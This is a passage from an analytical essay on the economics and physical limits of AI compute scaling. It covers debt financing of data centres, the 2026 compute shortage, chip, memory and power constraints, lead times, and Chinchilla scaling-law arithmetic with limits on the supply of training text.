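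In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi puts the money Anthropic already had at $131 billion. The new shares bring the total to about $236 billion, enough for almost six years of compute at the third quarter's rate. If compute spending kept growing 4x a year and revenue contributed nothing, the money would last about 19 months.

But $50 billion is only about 5% of the AI capex that UBS expects in 2026, so these deals are weak evidence about borrowing on the scale that continued growth would need. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 GW by the end of 2028. At the price of the first deal, that would take up to about $700 billion of debt. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share as before, it would back around $600 billion, and lenders would have to consider whether Broadcom itself could pay.

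A guarantee also moves risk to another company without removing it, and much of the risk ends up with the same few companies. Google sells compute to Anthropic, owns part of it and backs the rent on Anthropic's data centres. Google has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic might struggle to pay just as Google's cloud sales fell and used chips lost value. Broadcom would be asked to pay out on its guarantees while selling fewer chips. Lenders cannot spread this risk by backing several AI projects, because a fall in demand would damage all of them.

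Weaker borrowers are already showing signs of strain. UBS notes that investors have sold the debt of neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, because these companies borrow heavily upfront and depend on uncertain future income. Neoclouds account for about 8% of AI capex in UBS's estimates, while Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX account for 80%. UBS therefore thinks delays and mergers are more likely than a general collapse. Anthropic has warned its investors that its suppliers depend on outside financing, and that capacity it has ordered may arrive late, cost more or never arrive if that financing becomes unavailable.

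Epoch AI's conclusion holds for spending through most of 2027, which companies have largely planned and can probably fund. The conclusion is much less certain for 2028, when the hyperscalers would need far more outside money. Investors will probably provide it only if AI revenue keeps growing quickly.

### Demand and the 2026 shortage

Customers wanted more AI in 2026 than developers could supply. In late March, some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude reached their five-hour usage limits within 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic tightened limits at peak times and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began to shut down its video service Sora as use of its coding assistant surged.

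Usage limits on flat-rate plans are only weak evidence that customers would pay for more compute. Subscribers pay nothing extra for each additional request, so some of the excess demand would disappear at a higher price. Lennart Heim, who researches AI compute, told Scientific American that developers preferred to ration use so that everyone kept some access, though he expected prices to rise eventually.

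The prices developers themselves pay are better evidence, because they show that a buyer valued the compute enough to pay more. Rental prices rose early in the year. In the third quarter, $5 billion of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill was for short-term capacity, which cost far more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026).

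Epoch AI has also tried to compare total demand for tokens with the number that the world's chips could produce. Its *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could run a large open model. These chips could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 input tokens, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000, as requests often do when an AI agent works through a large body of code.

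Epoch AI estimates demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Capacity was therefore probably sufficient for short requests, but perhaps not for long ones. Even if capacity for short requests started at five times demand, demand would catch up in about a year and a half, with demand growing about 10x a year and capacity 3.4x.

The growth rate for demand is uncertain because it comes mainly from counts of tokens that Google and other providers processed, which cannot exceed what their capacity allowed. If they processed 10x more tokens in a year when chips could serve only 3.4x more, they must have used spare capacity, smaller models or more efficient software, and such savings could continue.

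A shortage in 2026 also doesn't prove that there will be enough demand for the data centres that open in 2028. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the shortage mainly shows that it ordered too little in 2025. Some customers are already looking for savings. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, cited by Khaleej Times, 59% of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because AI costs had exceeded their budgets. These models need compute too, but they bring less revenue to the developers whose promises support much of the borrowing.

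### How much revenue would repay the spending

A rough calculation shows how much revenue AI would have to bring in. Take $1 trillion of capex, the amount UBS expects in 2026, and assume the following:

- 65% pays for servers and networking equipment that last six years, as at Alphabet. The rest pays for data centres, which last 20 years. Alphabet gives a range of 7 to 40.
- Investors want a return of 8% a year, which is between the rates on the Lake Mariner debt and Anthropic's riskiest tranche.
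- Running costs are 2.4% of capex a year. This follows from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which puts a 1 GW data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run.

The equal yearly payment that repays an investment over *n* years with a return of *r* is:

**yearly payment = investment × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)**

This gives $141 billion a year for the equipment and $36 billion for the buildings. Running costs add $24 billion, for a total of about $200 billion a year. Investors who only wanted their money back would need about $150 billion a year. If the equipment lasted four years instead of six, an 8% return would require about $255 billion a year.

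UBS expects capex to total $3.9 trillion from 2026 to 2028, which would require about $780 billion a year in spending on compute by 2029. Developers have other costs too, so their customers would have to pay more than this, about $950 billion a year on Ashika's ratio of $1.20 to $1.25 in revenue for each dollar of compute. Anthropic and OpenAI currently have combined revenue of about $130 billion a year, based on Anthropic's run rate in October and the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI reported to investors in September. If they had to bring in the full $950 billion, their revenue would have to grow about sevenfold in three years, or almost double every year.

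Anthropic and OpenAI will not have to pay for all of the new capacity, because hyperscalers also use AI chips to improve their own advertising and search, and they rent chips to other customers. If the two companies used 40% of the new capacity, they would need about $380 billion a year in revenue, which means growth of about 1.4x a year. Adding cloud revenue to theirs would count some money twice, because cloud revenue includes their payments for compute.

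By this measure, the spending UBS expects is risky but could pay for itself. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* argues that the case for a bubble looks weaker than in 2025, because AI revenue has more than kept up with investment. Continuing to quadruple compute would be far harder to pay for. If capex grew 2.5x a year from $1 trillion in 2026, it would total almost $10 trillion by the end of 2028. Repaying that would take about $2.4 trillion a year from customers, or roughly 18 times what Anthropic and OpenAI earn today.

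## Power, chips, memory and construction time

Even with unlimited money, developers could add compute only as fast as other industries supplied electricity, chips, memory and buildings. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that these supplies would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute. The existing trend of 4x growth a year would lead to the same figure, so Epoch AI saw no physical reason for the trend to end before 2030. Reaching that figure by mid-2030 from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 would take growth of about 3.3x a year.

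### How Epoch AI calculated the limits in 2024

The power estimate started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed about 1,700 watts, counting its share of networking and cooling, so the whole run needed 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become 4x more energy-efficient by 2030, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to save another 2x, and training runs to last 3x longer:

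**27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW**

To see whether a developer could get that much power, Epoch AI projected that US data centres would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run could use about 8 GW.

No single site was likely to have 8 GW, so the run would have to span several. Training works in batches, so each site can process part of a batch and then exchange parameter updates with the others. On an 11,000 km fibre loop, signals would take about 0.11 seconds to complete the exchange, which is fast enough for runs far larger than 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

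Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year and assumed that the largest training run could use about 26% of the world's stock. In its median projection, that run would have 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Another limit comes from delay inside the training run. Each batch has to pass through the model's layers in order, and every layer involves a minimum wait, mostly while chips exchange results. Adding chips cannot remove this wait. Larger batches reduce the number of passes, but beyond a certain size they bring little benefit. The shortest possible run is therefore:

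**minimum training time = number of batches × number of layers × delay per layer**

One of Epoch AI's examples is a model with 700 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter in batches of 60 million tokens. To get through the resulting 230 million or so batches in nine months, each batch can take only a tenth of a second, which is enough time for about 850 layers at 120 microseconds per layer. The run would take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, 300 times what Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030.

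| Limit in 2030 (2024 estimates) | Assumed supply | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Data links between sites | 4–20 million gigabits per second | 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Delay inside the run | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

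Epoch AI expected power to limit developers first, followed by chips. It also estimated a limit from training data, and this estimate was the most uncertain.

The problem with power was how long it took to get, not its price. A gas power plant cost $900 to $2,500 per kilowatt, depending on whether it captured its carbon emissions, while H100s cost about $17,000 for each kilowatt they used. Developers could build gas and solar plants in under two years, but a new transmission line typically took about ten. New power plants waited an average of five years for a connection to the US grid, and transformers could take two years to arrive.

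### Electricity at the largest sites

So far, the largest sites have obtained power quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (2.3x a year). In November 2026, New Carlisle, an Amazon site that Anthropic uses, held the record with about 1,037 MW, compared with 946 MW at Colossus 2 (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). These figures cover only computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads add roughly 20% to 40%.

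Computing capacity at the record site has grown 3.3x a year, faster than power. Dividing that rate by the growth rate of power gives an efficiency gain of about 1.4x a year, which matches the 40% annual improvement Epoch AI found in leading AI chips.

Plans for 2028 suggest slower growth. The three sites due to set records that year have about half the power expected from the trend. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter. Across the planned sites, power grows about 1.5x a year, so computing capacity at the largest site would grow about 2.1x a year. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a slowdown because it rests on five planned sites whose size and opening dates are uncertain.

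The planned sites would still bring developers close to the power they may need for training in 2030. In the white paper *Scaling Intelligence*, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) projected that the largest training runs would draw 4 to 16 GW that year. They started from training compute growing 4x to 5x a year, then allowed for more efficient chips and longer runs, which left power growing 2.2x to 2.9x a year. They did not model in detail whether suppliers could provide that much power.

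If Fairwater becomes the largest site in mid-2028, the largest site's capacity would have to grow about 1.25x a year to reach 4 GW by the end of 2030, or about 2.1x a year to reach 16 GW. A developer would also have to devote the whole site to one training run, or link several sites, as Google DeepMind has done.

Total power for AI may grow faster than Epoch AI assumed in 2024. Epoch AI put the largest company's power in the United States at about 10 GW in 2030. OpenAI expects to reach that scale as early as 2027, though not necessarily all in one country.

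Figures for the largest sites can make power look easier to get than it is. Epoch AI lists a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of being completed, so its list leaves out projects still waiting for a grid connection and projects that local opposition stopped before work began.

A data centre can have trouble securing power even when it is next to a power plant. Amazon had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant beside its data centre in Pennsylvania. In 2024, two utilities tried to cap its purchase at 300 MW, arguing that the arrangement let Amazon avoid its share of grid costs.

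Expected completion dates have moved in both directions. In late 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Fairwater would be fully operational by September 2027, but it now expects this at least half a year later. The expected date for Meta's Hyperion site has moved earlier, from late 2029 or 2030 to 2028.

### Chips and packaging

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, said in January 2026 that its own output was limiting AI more than electricity was. Its managers said that large cloud companies had planned their power supplies five to six years earlier, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. This explains why power was available for the current boom, but it gives less reason to expect enough power for sites that companies began planning only after the boom started.

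An AI chip needs three components that are hard to obtain:

- Logic dies do the calculations. TSMC makes them on silicon discs called wafers.
- High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stores data and feeds it to the logic at high speed. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it.
- Advanced packaging joins the logic and memory with very short, dense connections. TSMC's version is called CoWoS.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the main shortage moved from packaging in late 2024 and early 2025 to memory later in 2025. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. They could get more logic by outbidding makers of phones and computers, but they mostly had to wait for new production capacity to get more memory or packaging.

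Logic chips are becoming harder to obtain too, because the newest AI chips, such as Nvidia's Rubin, use TSMC's 3-nanometre process. The blog ksinq (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI will take about 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. If so, AI chip designers can get about 1.4 times as many wafers in 2027 as in 2026 by displacing other customers. After that, taking all the remaining wafers would give them only 1.16 times as many as in 2027. Further growth would have to come from new factories or newer processes.

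TSMC is building and equipping around 20 factories at once, compared with four or five in the past (Shanghai Metals Market, *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*). Its second factory in Arizona should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned, and an additional 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan should follow in the first half of 2028 (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). But customers keep raising their orders. In October 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

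In January 2026, TSMC forecast that its AI chip business would grow at a mid-to-high-50s percent annual rate from 2024 to 2029, according to MarketBeat's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). If chips also become 1.3x to 1.4x more cost-effective each year, the computing power sold would grow about 2x to 2.2x a year, a little below the recent 2.5x. The forecast may be too low, because TSMC has since raised its estimate of total revenue growth in 2026 from about 30% to about 44%.

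Despite the shortages, chip production is on course to meet Epoch AI's 2024 projection. If 100 million H100-equivalents are 26% of the world's stock, the total is about 385 million. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If the stock doubled every year from then on, it would reach 385 million in early 2030. The current shortage is therefore due more to fast-growing demand than to slow growth in supply.

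### The memory shortage

Memory is in especially short supply because more AI chips are being made and each one has more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), about twice as much as its older H200. The four large designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of their component costs, according to Epoch AI.

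US export controls had freed some high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for American chip designers by cutting off Chinese buyers. In December 2024, just before the controls took effect, Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of HBM to China. American demand then absorbed nearly all of the supply in the second half of 2025.

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that all three major HBM suppliers had effectively sold out and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the machines inside them. Makers of ordinary memory can switch some production to HBM, as they did in 2024, but this leaves less memory for phones, computers and ordinary servers.

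Memory makers are earning far more as a result. Samsung forecast that its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 would rise more than 780% from a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). That figure covers all of Samsung Electronics' businesses, so it is only a rough guide to HBM prices.

### How much more compute each dollar buys

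The computing power that a dollar of AI chips buys has doubled about every two years, or grown 1.4x a year, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study. Epoch AI's more recent estimates are slightly lower, at 1.3x a year. Part of the gain comes from lower numerical precision. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. Developers can switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers only once, so further gains require even fewer bits per number or better chips.

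Energy efficiency has improved more slowly, doubling about every three years across the chips used for machine learning. At these rates, a dollar spent on chips in 2030 would buy 8 times as much computing power as in 2024. Each unit of computing would need a quarter as much energy, so the chips bought with that dollar would use twice as much electricity. Epoch AI calculated that the cost of building and running power plants for AI would rise from about 20% of the cost of the chips to about 40%.

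Shortages can offset some of the gain in cost-effectiveness. If memory makes up two-thirds of component costs, a 30% rise in its price adds 20% to the total. If chip makers raised their prices by the same percentage, a year's improvement of 1.3x would shrink to less than 1.1x. With spending growing 2.5x a year, compute would then grow about 2.7x instead of 3.3x.

### Why longer lead times could slow growth

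Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI that growth in compute would soon slow because larger projects take longer. Lead time here runs from planning a project to deploying the model it produces. They estimated it from the main thing a developer has to wait for at each level of investment:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
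| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The lead time rises by about four years between $30 million and $300 billion, a range of four tenfold increases, so Edelman and Ho estimated that each tenfold increase adds about a year.

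Edelman and Ho expected investors to fund perhaps a tenfold expansion, see what it earned, and then decide on the next. Investors could in theory avoid these repeated waits by paying for a thousandfold expansion at once, but Edelman and Ho thought this unlikely because the returns are so uncertain. Longer lead times would make investors wait longer at every stage.

OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and this was growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate it would have $1 trillion worth around 2030, but Edelman and Ho estimated that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

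Their rule of one year per tenfold increase does not produce a five-year delay by itself. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or about 1.8 tenfold increases:

**log₁₀(1,000 / 15) × 1 year ≈ 1.8 years**

This would move the date only from late 2030 to about late 2032. Edelman and Ho wrote that the delays "accumulate", but they gave no formula. One assumption that leads to 2035 is that each new order waits until the last one is finished, so every increase in lead time also slows all later growth. Suppose compute grows in steps of 2.2x, which used to take a year each. As lead times lengthen, the first five steps take about 1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 2.2 and 2.5 years, and the total delay comes to 4.9 years.

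The essay also mentions 8 months and 4 months as possible increases in lead time per tenfold increase, although 8 months does not match the main estimate of a year. The delay in reaching a trillion dollars depends heavily on both assumptions:

| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Delay if orders keep growing on schedule | Delay if each order waits for the last |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.6 years | 1.6 years |
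| 8 months | 1.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 12 months | 1.8 years | 4.9 years |

Long lead times do not have to slow growth if companies plan far enough ahead. Even if each factory takes five years to build, total output can still grow every year if companies start a larger factory each year. The large delay that Edelman and Ho describe therefore depends mainly on how long investors wait before placing the next order.

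### How the prediction has held up

Investors have waited much less before committing money than Edelman and Ho expected. Most of Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments are for capacity that has not yet earned anything, and hyperscalers repeatedly raised their capital spending plans during 2026.

Edelman and Ho's model implies that growth in compute would have slowed from 2.2x to between 1.8x and 2x in the first year, depending on how the delay works. Compute spending has also grown faster than that, at about 3x a year for OpenAI and 4x for Anthropic. At 3x a year, OpenAI's compute spending would reach a trillion dollars in spring 2029.

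This is a clear miss for the first year, but higher rental prices account for some of the growth in spending. Anthropic also avoided construction delays by renting Colossus 1, but the industry as a whole cannot avoid them by renting.

Construction has also been fast. xAI built the original Colossus in 122 days, which Edelman and Ho treated as an exception. Colossus 2 grew from 239 MW in October 2025 to 946 MW in June 2026, according to Epoch AI. Companies open large sites in stages, so they can use the first buildings while they build the rest. Epoch AI (2025) found that a gigawatt-scale data centre can take two years or less to build.

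These building times are not directly comparable with Edelman and Ho's lead times. Epoch AI starts counting when land clearing or construction becomes visible in satellite images or permits, so it leaves out much of the time spent finding land, getting permits and arranging power. A site that takes 18 months to build could have a lead time of three years.

The comparison is less certain for chip factories. TSMC announced its additional 3-nanometre factory in October 2026 and plans to start volume production there in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. Edelman and Ho allowed four to five years for a new factory, but their figure includes preparation that TSMC may have done before the announcement, and production could start later than planned.

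Edelman and Ho expected the longest delays at larger scales, so most of their prediction remains untested. They also thought developers could keep increasing training compute 5x a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their chips, so that growth might not slow until 2027. The smaller-than-expected sites planned for 2028 could be an early sign of the slowdown they predicted, or developers may be spreading their chips across more sites.

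## Returns from pretraining and the supply of text

Researchers measure how well a model learned to predict text in pretraining by its loss, where lower is better. To calculate the loss, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct next token, then average the results. A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14%.

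### The formula for loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then fitted a formula to their losses:

**L = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ**

- *L* is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- *E* is the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The estimate was 1.69.
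- *N* is the number of parameters. The term with *N* is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- *D* is the number of training tokens. The term with *D* is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.
- *A* and *B* (406.4 and 410.7) set the size of the two terms, and the exponents α and β (0.34 and 0.28) set how fast they fall.

The two terms above the floor make up the reducible loss. For Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. Most of Gopher's reducible loss came from too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore used a similar amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Chinchilla also scored more than 7 percentage points higher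 than Gopher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

At 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, a compute budget *C* equals 6*ND*, and a developer has to choose between a larger model and more text. The return on compute follows in three steps:

1. With *C* fixed, a model that is 1% larger gets about 1% fewer tokens. The best split is the point where the loss saved by the larger model equals the loss added by the missing text, which means α*A* / *N*ᵅ = β*B* / *D*ᵝ.
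2. This equation keeps the two terms in a constant ratio as the budget grows. To satisfy it, *N* has to grow as *C* to the power β / (α + β), and *D* as *C* to the power α / (α + β).
3. Putting these back into the formula makes both terms shrink at the same rate, with this exponent:

**exponent on compute = αβ / (α + β) = (0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154**

Ten times more compute leaves 10^(−0.154), or about 70%, of the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times as much compute. If pretraining compute grew 5x a year, as it has for the largest known training runs, the halving would take 2.8 years. At 2.5x a year, the recent growth rate of chip sales, it would take 4.9 years.

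Suppose a training run ends with a reducible loss of 0.25. Ten times the compute lowers it to about 0.176, and another tenfold increase lowers it to 0.123. The second step removes less loss than the first and takes ten times as much compute, but each step removes about 30% of the remaining reducible loss. Whether returns are shrinking or steady therefore depends on whether one measures the reduction in points of loss or as a percentage.

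### How certain the constants are

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants did not fit the data well. They recovered 240 of the original results from a chart by reading the position and colour of each dot, then refitted the same formula. The new fit has a loss floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.348 for model size and 0.366 for data. The exponent on compute becomes 0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute instead of 90. The multiple would be about 60 if both exponents were one standard error lower, and about 40 if both were one standard error higher.

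The original fit was off because the fitting software stopped too early, as one of the paper's lead authors later confirmed. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse. The old constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues used 20 for Chinchilla, based on their other two methods. The new constants give about 20, which agrees with those methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the practical advice robust.

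Nobody can observe the floor directly, and small changes in its estimated value substantially change how much further scaling could reduce loss. The old and new constants predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, 1.94 and 1.97 respectively, but the loss that further scaling could remove falls from 0.25 with the old constants to 0.16 with the new ones.

The shape of the formula may also need revision. *Skaling* (2026) tested an alternative on several sets of training runs. When both formulas were fitted to one full set, they predicted the most distant runs about equally well. With only a limited selection from that set, the error of Hoffmann's formula was about six times as large. This is a reason for some caution about forecasts for runs hundreds of times larger than any published experiment.

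### Why another formula gives a million

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, seems to give a far worse return. It reports that loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.050, so halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05), or 2²⁰, about a million times the compute.

The philosopher Toby Ord bases his argument that scaling is extremely inefficient on this figure. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. He writes that powers above 3 are rare in computer science, and that a problem whose compute requirements grew this steeply would rarely count as tractable. Ord told the careers advice group 80,000 Hours that halving the loss a second time would take another million times the compute,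 and that a third halving would probably be "game over".

The million applies to the total loss, while the 49 and the 90 apply only to the part above the floor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula with no floor, although they noted that progress had to flatten out before the loss reached zero. If there is a floor, the total falls by a smaller percentage than the part above it. A 1% increase in compute lowers the part above the floor by 0.154%. If that part is a third of the total, the total falls by only 0.051%, which gives almost exactly the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found.

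The match is partly luck, because the two teams used different text and counted parameters differently, but it shows that one law can produce both exponents. Total loss is also a poor measure of future progress. Half of Chinchilla's loss would be 0.97, far below either estimate of the floor, so no amount of compute could reach it. A floor would also make the loss curve in the Chinchilla paper bend away from a straight line, even if returns on the part of the loss that models can still reduce were not falling. Ord points out this bend and takes it as a sign of even worse scaling.

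Much of Ord's argument still holds if halving an error takes only 49 times as much compute. That is still a large increase, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before. Ord also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each step but don't change the exponent, so the next step still takes a multiple of the compute used for the last. In February 2026 he wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that the steady gains come from exponential growth in inputs, and that this growth cannot continue forever.

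Scaling could still be a good investment despite this. Ord himself notes that a small technical improvement could be worth a lot of money, for example if it let a model take over work it used to get wrong.

### When text stops growing

Kaplan and colleagues thought that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2 times. The difference came largely from the earlier team's reliance on losses measured early in training, which biased its advice towards large models trained for too short a time, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Under Hoffmann's advice, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text, compared with about 3.5 times under Kaplan's, which made the supply of text a possible limit on scaling.

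If a developer runs out of new text, the data term in the formula stops falling. Extra compute can still go into a larger model, but that shrinks only the other term. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the data term makes up 49% of the reducible loss in a well-balanced run, so that share would remain however large the model became. The table starts from the largest balanced run that the available text allows:

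| Compute after the text runs out | Reducible loss left if text keeps growing | Reducible loss left if text is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 100% | 100% |
| 10x | 66% | 72% |
| 100x | 44% | 59% |
| 1,000x | 29% | 53% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 49% |

If the supply of text stops growing, the first tenfold increase in compute still helps almost as much as it would have otherwise. Later increases help less because the part of the loss that depends on model size has already shrunk. Going from 100x to 1,000x compute cuts the remaining loss by about 10%, compared with 34% if text had kept growing. This is the stronger kind of diminishing returns, where each multiple of compute helps less than the one before.

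### How much public text exists

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, later revised with figures for 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the stock of text from the size of Google's index. They put the index at about 250 billion pages with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each, or about 440 trillion tokens at four bytes per token. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

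Villalobos and colleagues judged that 10% to 40% of web text, after removal of duplicates, was good enough for training. They also assumed that training on the same text several times could be equivalent to having three to five times as much text. The two adjustments roughly cancel out, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

The largest training datasets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and were growing 2.4x a year. At that rate, they would reach the full stock of about 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years, so Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use all of it around 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032. A model trained on the full stock, with its size balanced against the amount of data, would have 20 trillion parameters and take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train, 100 times as much as Grok 4.

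Developers may reach the limit sooner because they often train models on more text than the 20-to-1 ratio implies. As *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, that ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, using 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20, with the same training compute, raises the reducible loss by only 4%. The model is less than half the size, so each answer takes less than half as much compute, but training requires 2.2 times as much text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this practice would bring the limit forward by about a year, to runs of around 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

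The limit may matter less by 2030 than these dates suggest. The largest run that Epoch AI considered feasible by then, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, is only four times the size of the run that would use up the median stock. On the formula, that fourfold increase would leave 80% of the reducible loss, compared with 78% if text were unlimited. The limit would matter more if the web holds only 130 trillion tokens. A balanced run would then use up the good text at about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the remaining growth to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would leave 61% of the reducible loss, compared with 47% if text were unlimited.

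### Using the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how quickly text loses value when a model trains on it repeatedly. They trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters and extended Hoffmann's formula by replacing the number of tokens with an effective number:

**effective tokens = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R / R\*))**

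Here *U* is the number of different tokens, *R* is the number of passes through them after the first, and *R\** is a constant estimated at about 15. The first pass counts in full, and each later pass counts for a little less than the one before.

| Passes over the same text | Equivalent amount of new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1x |
| 4 | 3.7x |
| 16 | 10.5x |
| 40 | 14.9x |
| Unlimited | 16x |

Training a model on the same text four times is almost as good as training it once on four times as much text. In one test, a model trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. Passes beyond about the 16th add little, and too many can do harm. In some models trained for 44 passes, the loss began to rise partway through.

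Muennighoff and colleagues also found that a developer short of text should use more of any extra compute for additional passes over the text and less for a larger model. Mixing in computer code had up to the same effect as doubling the text, even on tests that involved only ordinary language.

The 2028 estimate already includes these gains, because Villalobos and colleagues counted repeated passes in the 400 trillion. A different type of model might extract more from the same text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) used the same formula to compare ordinary language models, which predict text from left to right, with diffusion models, which learn to fill in gaps anywhere in a passage. The diffusion models did better when text was scarce. Developers would have to change the basic design of their models to benefit, so this is more a possible remedy than a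 current one.

### Private, visual and synthetic data

Social media and messaging apps hold far more text than the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that each holds about a quadrillion tokens, which would bring the total to 3 quadrillion when added to a high estimate for the web. Because datasets were growing so fast, even this would delay the limit by only about a year and a half. Much of the text from social media and messaging apps consists of private messages, it belongs to competing companies, and its quality is probably lower.

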